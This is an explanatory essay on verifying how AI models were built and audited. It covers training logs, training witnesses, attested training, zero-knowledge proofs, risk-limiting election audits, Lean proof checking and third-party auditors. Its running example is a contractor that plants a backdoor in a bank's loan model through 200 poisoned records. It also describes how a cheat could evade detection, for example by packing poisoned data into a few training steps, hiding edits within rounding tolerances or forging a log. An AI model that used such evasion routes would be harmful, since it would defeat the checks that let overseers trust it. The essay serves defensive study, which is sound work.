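A signature on a model file shows who released it and lets the bank detect a swap during download, but it doesn't show that the contractor was honest or its computers secure. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that an intruder who controls a company's build system can get valid signatures on malicious files, as happened with LiteLLM. Signatures are also only as strong as the cryptography behind them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected, but they did not name the algorithms that are, so the public can't tell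 whether these include any signature methods.

A provenance record lists what went into the model, such as the datasets, the program versions, the settings and any ready-made model the contractor started from. The list can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that it relied on 11,508 packages containing about 392 million lines of code.

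The record is only as reliable as whoever writes it, even in industry formats for signed build records such as SLSA and in-toto. An intruder who controls the training computers, or the system that signs the records, can produce a valid record for a poisoned run. With ordinary software, an outsider could expose a false record by repeating the build.

### Why retraining gives a different file

The rounding differences that can activate a backdoor also make training hard to repeat. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get different results for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

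Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences in the sums grow over millions of steps. If the bank retrained the loan model itself, the hash of its file would probably differ from the contractor's even if the contractor had been honest.

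Cesarano and Monperrus propose verifying different stages in different ways. Some stages, such as cleaning the data or converting the finished model to another format, can give identical output every time, so an outsider can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training step then needs to be verified by other means. In the loan example, the bank could run the agreed cleaning program on its own 200,000 records and compare the hash of the result with that of the contractor's file. The hashes would differ if the contractor had added 200 invented loans, or had lost a district's borrowers, whether on purpose or through a careless conversion. But the bank would still need evidence that the contractor trained on that file.

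In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can repeat exactly, even on a different make of chip. They fixed the order of every sum, forced all chips to round in the same way, and calculated each random number directly from a seed and its position in the sequence. They also fixed the order of the training text, so it doesn't depend on how many machines share the work. The company Gensyn had produced the model by September 2026, and it is an exception to what Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that April, that training is inherently non-reproducible.

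Gensyn published a hash for every one of the roughly 81,000 training steps. An auditor can rerun a step on a single computer and check that the hash matches bit for bit. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one of their GPUs would take about two and a half years to rerun the entire training, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. If somebody added undeclared text to one step, nobody would detect the fraud until a volunteer reran that step.

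The main drawback is that the method was about five times slower than ordinary training software on the same 48 GPUs, and nearly seven times slower with the hash after every step. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what a comparable open model used, and its model does worse on standard tests. Donaghy and colleagues also describe the arithmetic library behind the method as proprietary. An auditor who can't read the library's source code has to trust Gensyn's own software to check the model.

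### Rerunning parts of a logged training run

Even when training isn't exactly repeatable, a developer can keep a log that lets someone else rerun parts of it and get nearly the same weights. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that governments use such logs to check that companies and other countries obey rules on training large models. The proposal builds on "proof of learning" (Jia et al., 2021). If the contractor had to convince the bank, the method would work as follows.

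1. During training, the contractor saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the random seed and the data in the order the program used it.
2. It gives the bank hashes of all this, so that it can't alter the log later.
3. The bank picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_{i+k}, which are k training steps apart.
4. The contractor loads these checkpoints and the matching data onto computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The computers rerun the k steps from W_i and arrive at weights W′.
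5. The bank accepts the segment if ‖W_{i+k} − W′‖ < ε. The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and ε is an allowance for rounding.

The bank never sees the contractor's data or weights, and it pays to rerun only a small part of the training. But if the log has 1,000 segments and the contractor cheated in one, rerunning 50 random segments will catch it only 5% of the time. The allowance ε is another weakness, because the contractor could try to hide a small change within it.

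A contractor might also invent a log that leads to a rigged model. In the simplest case, the contractor claims that the rigged weights were the random starting point and that no training had yet happened. Shavit therefore requires the starting weights to come from a known random number generator and a short seed. This should also block the backdoors that cryptographers hide in a model's random numbers, since the contractor couldn't choose those numbers to match a secret. Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know which weights will result.

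Researchers have since found ways to fool the original version of proof of learning. Shavit's requirements are stricter, because a government might spend more on forging a log than the training itself cost. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) still consider proof of learning too fragile to rely on.

A log also omits any training that the developer doesn't declare. To detect such training, Shavit proposed that AI chips record a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments, and that inspectors examine a sample of the chips. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding a secret run of around 10²⁵ calculations among ten million chips within 30 days of its end. These inspections would help little against the swap that Forethought worries about, in which somebody replaces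 an audited model with a disloyal copy, because making the copy might need only a little extra training, far less than 10²⁵ calculations.

### Training Witnesses

In September 2026 Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the rerunning onto the developer's own machines. A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following at every step:

1. It takes short fingerprints of the weights, of the running averages that the training program keeps between steps, and of the batch of data.
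2. After the step, it fingerprints the new weights and averages.
3. It computes a random number from the record so far, which decides whether to check this step. In the main tests, it checked 1% of steps.
4. If the step is selected, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The bank then needs only an ordinary processor to check the chain of records and confirm that the delivered weights match a fingerprint in it. It can also ask whether a particular piece of data was part of the training.

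Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would normally be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply each table of weights θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns than θ, and hash the product θQ. They proved that changing only a few weights almost certainly changes this product, so a cheat who wants to preserve it must change many.

The method made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times the memory on a model with 2 billion weights, split across two GPUs. Liu and Sharma measured this over 100 million tokens, a small fraction of a real training run for a model that size.

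They also report that the method catches nearly every attack large enough to matter, but their tests spread the undeclared data evenly through the training. The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many training steps contain such data, and it follows the same formula as in the search for a trigger.

Suppose an attacker adds the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, one per training step. If the recording program checks 1% of steps, the chance of catching the attacker is about 92%. Packing the same documents into ten steps lowers that chance to about 10%. Checking 30% of steps would raise it to 97%, but the program would have to check 30 times as many steps. The attacker can't keep retrying until no dishonest step gets checked, because the verifier treats an abandoned run as a failure.

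The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that nobody can break the hashes and signatures, which most of computer security also assumes. The second is that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify the recording program. This is much less certain, because the program runs on the trainer's own computer and protects its secret keys by scrambling its code. A malicious contractor could spend as long as it liked trying to reverse-engineer it. Liu and Sharma call the second assumption an engineering assumption, and their formal proofs rely on a slower, cryptographically secure way of running the program.

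The verifier doesn't have to see the training program either. The method shows that the contractor used the same program throughout, and limits the program's size so that the contractor can't hide much data in it. But if the bank doesn't read the program, it won't discover whether the contractor has weighted different kinds of error to suit itself.

### Attested training

Secure hardware offers another way to protect the record from the trainer. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, explain that it runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and lets outsiders verify which code ran. In attested training, as Zingg and colleagues describe it, the evidence builds up in this order:

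1. The hardware takes a hash of the training program as it loads, and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified.
2. The program records hashes of the training data it reads and of the weights it produces.
3. These go into a signed report.
4. The user checks the signatures back to the chip maker, then compares the hashes with the program, the data and the model that the developer supplied.

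If the contractor changes the program or the data, the hashes no longer match. The bank doesn't need to rerun anything, but it needs the program, the data and the weights to compare with the report. Zingg and colleagues therefore argue that the public gets the full benefit only when the developer publishes all three. A contractor that wants to keep them private could show them to an auditor instead.

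Zingg and colleagues conclude that attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip maker. This is probably a good trade for the bank, since the chip maker has no stake in who gets a loan. It would be a worse trade for a government that distrusts the chip maker's country. The computer's owner also remains a threat. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to a chip to be able to defeat its protections, though the attempt would usually leave damage an inspector could see.

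Attestation is faster than cryptographic proofs, but Zingg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that researchers had shown it to be practical only for small models and for fine-tuning. They attribute this mainly to hardware limits, which may soon disappear because some Nvidia GPUs now also have protected environments.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the chip maker. With one, the contractor could convince anybody that it had carried out a precisely described calculation correctly, without revealing the weights or the loan records. The contractor first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that bind it to particular data and weights. It then rewrites each training step as a set of equations, one of which might be

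new weight = old weight − step size × gradient,

where the gradient measures how the loss changes as that weight changes. Finally, it proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments.

The verifier can catch a false answer by asking random questions instead of checking every equation. Much of training is adding up long lists of products, and a technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial of low degree d, and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the arithmetic uses p different numbers, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/p. In many of these systems p has about 77 digits, which makes the risk negligible.

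Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. The times in the table come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Because the hardware and methods differ, the times show only the rough scale.

| Model | Number of weights | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple formula) | About 1,000 | The whole training run | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
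| MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | One training step | 5 minutes |
| VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
| Language models | 3 to 13 billion | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 2 to 4 minutes |

Xia and colleagues estimate that the proof in the last row takes about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. At that rate, a month of training would take 83 years to prove on the same hardware. One reason is that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes a total of 2.9 terabytes of memory. The program has to work through it one layer at a time.

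Shorter fine-tuning runs are more manageable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step in its less demanding setting, or roughly two days for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the combined proof for all 10,000 steps in about an eighth of a second.

The figure of 13 billion weights overstates the scale of the training, because the fine-tuning in these experiments leaves the original model frozen and trains only a small set of additional weights. If the contractor built the bank's report-writing model this way, it could prove that it had added nothing but the agreed training. The proof wouldn't cover how somebody else trained the original model, which might already have a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

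Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights do on them. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tailor the model to the questions or substitute one that performs better on the test. The bank could use this to measure a gap between two districts, but it would be no more likely to find a rare trigger than with an ordinary test. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, by adding up timings of the main operations on made-up numbers.

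Faster hardware may make it feasible to prove larger training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal by Peigné and colleagues to prove even the largest runs with dedicated equipment, but they class it as a formal sketch.

### Honest training on poisoned data

Suppose the contractor adds the 200 invented loans for €19,317 to the training file, declares that file as its data, and trains on it exactly as agreed. The model will have the backdoor, but the rerun segments will match, the hardware will sign the report, and a zero-knowledge proof will pass. These checks confirm only that the contractor trained on the declared file.

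Verified training still helps the bank. If the bank or an auditor can see the declared file, they can compare it with the bank's own records, knowing that the contractor really used it. Verified training also exposes changes made to the weights after training, because the delivered weights would no longer match those at the end of the record. It doesn't detect a backdoor that a compiler adds later, or a change to the cut-off score at the bank.

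The comparison works because the bank has a list of the loans it made, but nobody has a similar list for the public web. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit of their model lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", which is too strong. The auditor can be certain which text the model learned from, but would still have to find a few hundred poisoned documents among 400 billion tokens. Screening the text with another language model might find some of them. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages at those addresses can change after training. Some of the text may also come from other language models, which can pass on their own traits.

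Zingg and colleagues suggest giving the developer less control over the training data. The developer would publish a hash of a large dataset, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which part to use and in what order. This would prevent attacks that work by ordering the data. A malicious developer would also have to plant more poisoned data to be sure that enough of it was selected, which might make it easier to find. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether this reduces attacks without making the models worse.

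Even if an auditor finds poisoned documents, it is hard to prove who is responsible. The developer can say it collected them from the web without knowing they were poisoned, and even a perfect record of the training would not contradict that claim.

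## Can a result be checked without trusting the system that produced it?

If people can check a result directly, it matters much less who built the system. The West Virginia engineers who measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road didn't need to know how the software was written. Election officials can check their results cheaply, and mathematicians can check theirs almost completely. A bank can check only some of its loans, and often years later.

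### Elections that don't depend on the software

Some American touchscreen voting machines kept votes only in electronic form. If the software swapped votes, the stored record would be wrong too, and officials would have nothing else to check the total against. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a standard that such machines fail. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may still contain faults or malicious code, but a wrong outcome must leave evidence that someone could find.

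A touchscreen voting machine is software-independent if it also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check. If the law accepts that paper as the official ballot, officials can correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election. Rivest and Wack call this strong software independence, as opposed to the weak kind, where officials can use the paper only to detect an error.

Testing voting machines on election day is no substitute for a paper record that voters can check. A failed test reveals a fault but not whether the fault changed the outcome, and officials have no obvious remedy except another election. Rivest and Wack mention a system that lost 4,400 votes because it could store only 3,000 instead of the 10,000 it should have held. They think such tests would probably have missed the problem. Paper records also have a weakness, because voters have to read them, and a blind voter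 who uses software to read the printout aloud has to trust that software.

### How many ballots to count by hand

Officials can usually check an election result by hand-counting a random sample of the paper ballots instead of all of them. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the risk-limiting audit, in which officials keep drawing ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, and otherwise count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count when the reported winner actually lost, whatever caused the wrong result.

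Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, and the officials choose a risk limit of 5%. In the simplest version of the audit, they keep a running figure T, which starts at 1.

1. They draw a ballot at random.
2. If it is for A, they multiply T by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. If it is for B, they multiply T by 2 × 0.45 = 0.9.
3. They confirm the result if T reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Otherwise they draw again, or give up and count every ballot.

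To see why the target is 20, suppose the election was really a tie. The average multiplier is then (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1, so T behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't borrow has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20. If A lost, the chance is even smaller.

If A really won 55% of the vote, T tends to grow. Its logarithm rises by an average of

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

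per ballot and has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the audit takes about 3.0/0.0050 = 600 ballots on average. The size of the electorate doesn't enter into the calculation, so 600 is enough for a large city or a whole country. The margin matters much more. With a margin of 2 points instead of 10, the same calculation gives about 15,000 ballots. Lindeman and Stark estimate that roughly 97 of California's 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's win there in 2008, at a 10% risk limit, because Obama's reported share was 61.1%.

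Real audits can be far bigger. Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, though Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

An audit works only if the paper ballots are trustworthy. Officials need an accurate list of the batches to draw a fair sample. They must also be able to show that nobody altered, added or lost ballots. Otherwise, Lindeman and Stark warn, the audit "might be mere theater". Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark by hand, because voters may not look at what a machine prints.

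### Proofs that a small program can check

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, not just a sample, if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that this design requires trust in the kernel but not in the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. People can rely on that proof without reading it or trusting Claude.

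Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, hoped for the same with software, and would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code. The proof checker would reject any step the system made up, and Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to sneak a false proof past such a small checker.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, but it also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the two failures to unrelated bugs. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean because its author had copied the design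 of that part from Lean.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which a separate checker caught a false proof that the main one had accepted. That is a fair criticism of the record so far, but anyone running an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have been safe this time. Lean's developers fixed their own bug within an hour of the report. In October they added four more checkers, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes that would let it accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Lean's own compiler could also introduce a fault, so the developers made a second version of the checker in Rust. They reason, much as Wheeler did about compilers, that the same fault is unlikely to be in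 both versions.

### Is it the right statement?

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false. This error is fairly harmless because no valid proof of the false statement exists.

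A formal statement that is easier to prove than the claim it is meant to express is dangerous, because checkers will accept a valid proof of it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately misleading version, which requires only that the sum of two primes minus the even number equal 0, using subtraction that gives 0 instead of a negative result. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for 20, because 6 − 20 comes out as 0. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, since the statement as written is true.

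Honest authors also leave gaps. According to Xena, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Checking the code also doesn't check the written argument published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof, though the formal proof can still be sound.

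Reading the statement may itself take a lot of work. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, and the definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines. Xena reported having met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest set of definitions.

Proofs about software have similar limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because the proofs cover the compiled code, they hold even if the compiler has been tampered with, as in Thompson's attack. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical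 model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs can't crash or misuse memory. Such a proof wouldn't rule out a loan program that approves every request for €19,317, because the program could do that without crashing or misusing memory.

A designer who writes both the program and its specification (the formal statement of what it should do) can make the proof trivial. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that always answers 0 will pass. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced another team's method for having a language model write checked programs. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones stated no condition on the answer. Only 1.9% had a proof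 tied to the separate specification. A program without that tie may still be correct, but its verification shows very little. Vempaty and colleagues' own system always ties the proof to the specification, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, an article about a tool for checking software designs, that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". The bank can state some properties of a good loan decision, such as that a change of address alone shouldn't alter it. But the property it cares about most is that the model refuses only people who wouldn't repay, and it can't check this without lending to the people the model refused. The refusals are software-dependent in Rivest and Wack's terms, because someone could tamper with them and no other record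 would show it. Approved loans are easier to check, since the repayments arrive in the bank's own accounts.

Bad medical advice from a program is also hard to detect from outcomes. A doctor who follows the advice sees how the patient fares, but not how the same patient would have fared on another treatment. Patients sometimes recover despite bad advice. A randomized trial of the advice could show that it does harm on average, but usually not which patients it harmed.

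People may not agree on the right ranking. A cheap flight with a long stopover suits one traveller and not another. An auditor can check whether a booking site follows its published ranking rule, but people may still disagree about whether the rule is fair.

The reports that the bank's language model writes on business borrowers can be checked only in part. An employee can compare every figure in a report with the borrower's accounts, and would catch an invented debt. To catch a lawsuit that the model left out, the employee would have to search the original documents, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

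### Second models, human reviewers and later outcomes

The bank could buy a second loan model from another supplier and investigate the cases where the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 2% of applications. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.04%. But if half of each model's errors have a common cause, both are wrong on at least 1%, which is 25 times as many. The bank would not investigate those applications, because the two models agree on them.

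Common causes are likely here. Both suppliers would probably train on the bank's records, including the few odd loans from the district where it closed its branch. They may also use the same software libraries. If the first model has been in use for some years, the newer records contain no repayments from the people it refused, so the second supplier would learn from data that the first had shaped.

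Rivest and Wack considered the same question for a proposed US voting standard, which would have let voters verify their choices on two systems from different vendors instead of on paper. They recommended dropping that option, arguing that a rule requiring different vendors would be hard to enforce and probably wouldn't remove the dependence on software.

A second model is more useful against a backdoor, as long as the two suppliers aren't working together. If a clearly unqualified applicant asks for exactly €19,317, the contractor's model approves the loan, but an unrelated model gives a very low score. Untampered models often disagree about borderline applicants, so the bank should first check the applications where the scores differ most. The contractor could avoid notice by using the backdoor only for borderline applicants, but that would make the backdoor less useful.

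Somebody still has to decide which model is right. In elections, Lindeman and Stark suggest that officials can have a second, unofficial system read all the ballots. If its count gives a different winner, officials count every ballot by hand. If it gives the same winner, both systems are right or both are wrong, so officials only need to audit the second one against the paper ballots. The bank could ask loan officers to review a random sample of files in the same way, but their judgement is a less reliable standard than a paper ballot, because two careful officers may disagree about the same applicant.

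Sampling is also less effective for loans than for elections, because an election has one result and the bank makes thousands of separate decisions. Turning a tie into a 10-point win requires switching one vote in twenty, and a change that large can be detected in a sample of a few hundred ballots. If 30 of the bank's 60,000 approved loans came through a backdoor, a random sample of 600 files would include at least one of them only about 26% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, officers would have to review nearly 6,000 files, and they would still have to recognise the loan as a bad decision.

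The bank should pick the files for review itself, after the model has made its decisions, so that the contractor can't prepare for the check. Officers should reach their own view before they see the model's score, or they may go along with it. They also need the applicant's original documents. An officer who reads only a summary by the contractor's language model has to trust that model, just as the blind voter has to trust the software that reads the printout aloud.

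The best check the bank has on the model is whether borrowers later repay, provided that it keeps the records itself. It can even check refusals, by lending to some of the applicants the model rejected. Suppose it lends to 400 of them, chosen at random in one district, and 90% repay when the model predicted 60%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 120 borrowers, so the model must be badly wrong about that group, whether through rigging or honest error. But the loans take years to run. If the contractor replaces the model every six months, the bank will have stopped using it long before the repayment results are in.

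## Who should do the checking, and what does the law require?

If the bank wants its loan model judged before the repayments come in, somebody has to examine the model and how the contractor made it. The contractor could do this itself, and it has full access, but it also has the strongest motive to hide a problem. The bank has good reason to look, but it sees only what the contract allows. A third-party auditor, which neither built nor bought the system, could be neutral and still have good access. But the audited company usually picks and pays the auditor, who may lose the next contract by finding too many problems. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in India.

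### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. For a random half of them, they changed four things:

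- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the two sets of readings agreed. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

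The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges took readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could see how honestly the ordinary auditors were reporting.

Auditors under the old system were not honest. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Many auditors had probably measured nothing. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

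Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that rate by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest firms.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the way the regulator punished violations. The regulator rarely took severe action over small ones, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time.

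The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee without auditing honestly. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

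### How much of this carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same, and a regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund without knowing anything about neural networks. The back-checks work well for favouritism, because a second auditor can run the same 3,060 test applications through the same weights and should get almost exactly the same answers. They are harder to use for backdoors, because a search for one usually finds nothing. A second auditor who also finds nothing hasn't shown that the first one looked, so an auditor paid for agreement could earn the full bonus without searching.

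A possible remedy is to test auditors on cases where somebody already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal (Rahman, 2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could include models with planted backdoors among those it sends to auditors, much as Anthropic did when it tested its own checks on saboteur models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend related exercises, led by the US government, in which security companies try to poison leading developers' models and teams from the intelligence agencies attack the computers that hold them. Planted backdoors would expose lazy auditors, though an auditor who catches every one might still miss a backdoor of a different design.

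Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with several dozen contributors, puts the specialised workforce for the most advanced AI systems at a few hundred people, many of them in government institutes. METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff. An auditor needs months to learn how a large developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when a client takes that long to understand.

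### What an auditor of AI needs

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that AI developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether they followed them. They proposed giving third-party auditors access to private information under secure conditions. They left open whether the auditor should be a private firm, a government agency or an independent body with legal powers, and asked for a task force to work out who would pay. In *Filling Gaps in Trustworthy Development of AI*, published in the journal *Science* in 2021, Avin and colleagues again argued for third-party auditing, and also proposed bounties and the sharing of incident reports.

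*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of audit and says for each whether the auditor could catch a company that was lying.

| Level | Time and access | Could it expose deliberate deception? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | No; the auditor largely believes the company | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Unlikely; it finds negligence and cherry-picked results | $1 million or more |
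| 3 | Years; all weights and training data, records of computer use | Most of it, unless someone has compromised the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Yes, apart from wholly new methods | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It calls the third very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. The audits it recommends for the near term would therefore miss a competent malicious designer, as it acknowledges. They could still expose some tampering that the company doesn't know about. At the second level, for example, auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers use, which could reveal that an employee had swapped in another.

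Auditors need access to the system, but they can often only query it as a black box, which limits what an audit can find. They also need legal protection, because a researcher who probes a company's defences from outside, without special treatment, may have to break the terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "safe harbors" that protect such work as long as the auditor follows established good practice. It also suggests that auditors working inside a company treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company, as financial auditors already do.

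Independent pay for auditors is the part of the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for repeat business or early access to the next model. The proposal lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as other sources of money. It doesn't choose between them, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies such as the one in Gujarat. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit, because there are so few leading developers.

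Finally, an auditor needs the right to publish. As of December 2025, evaluators of advanced models almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated individually with developers, and some developers didn't name their evaluators. A company can still keep some details private. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety report and stated publicly whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone that the missing passages were harmless.

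### What developers object to

Developers who fear for their trade secrets can ask for more than a secure room and a confidentiality agreement. One option is a "clean team" like those used before mergers, whose members read the other side's confidential files and stay out of any decision where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test software that lets each side protect its material from the other, though only on small systems that customers don't use. A harder problem is that a few auditors would serve several rival developers, and knowledge could pass between those developers even if nobody leaked a file.

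The security objection deserves more weight here, because anyone with deep access to a model might steal or alter it. A lead auditor can reduce that risk by dividing the task so that nobody sees everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. That would protect the documents, but an auditor looking for deception would then depend on a summary from a system that the developer may control.

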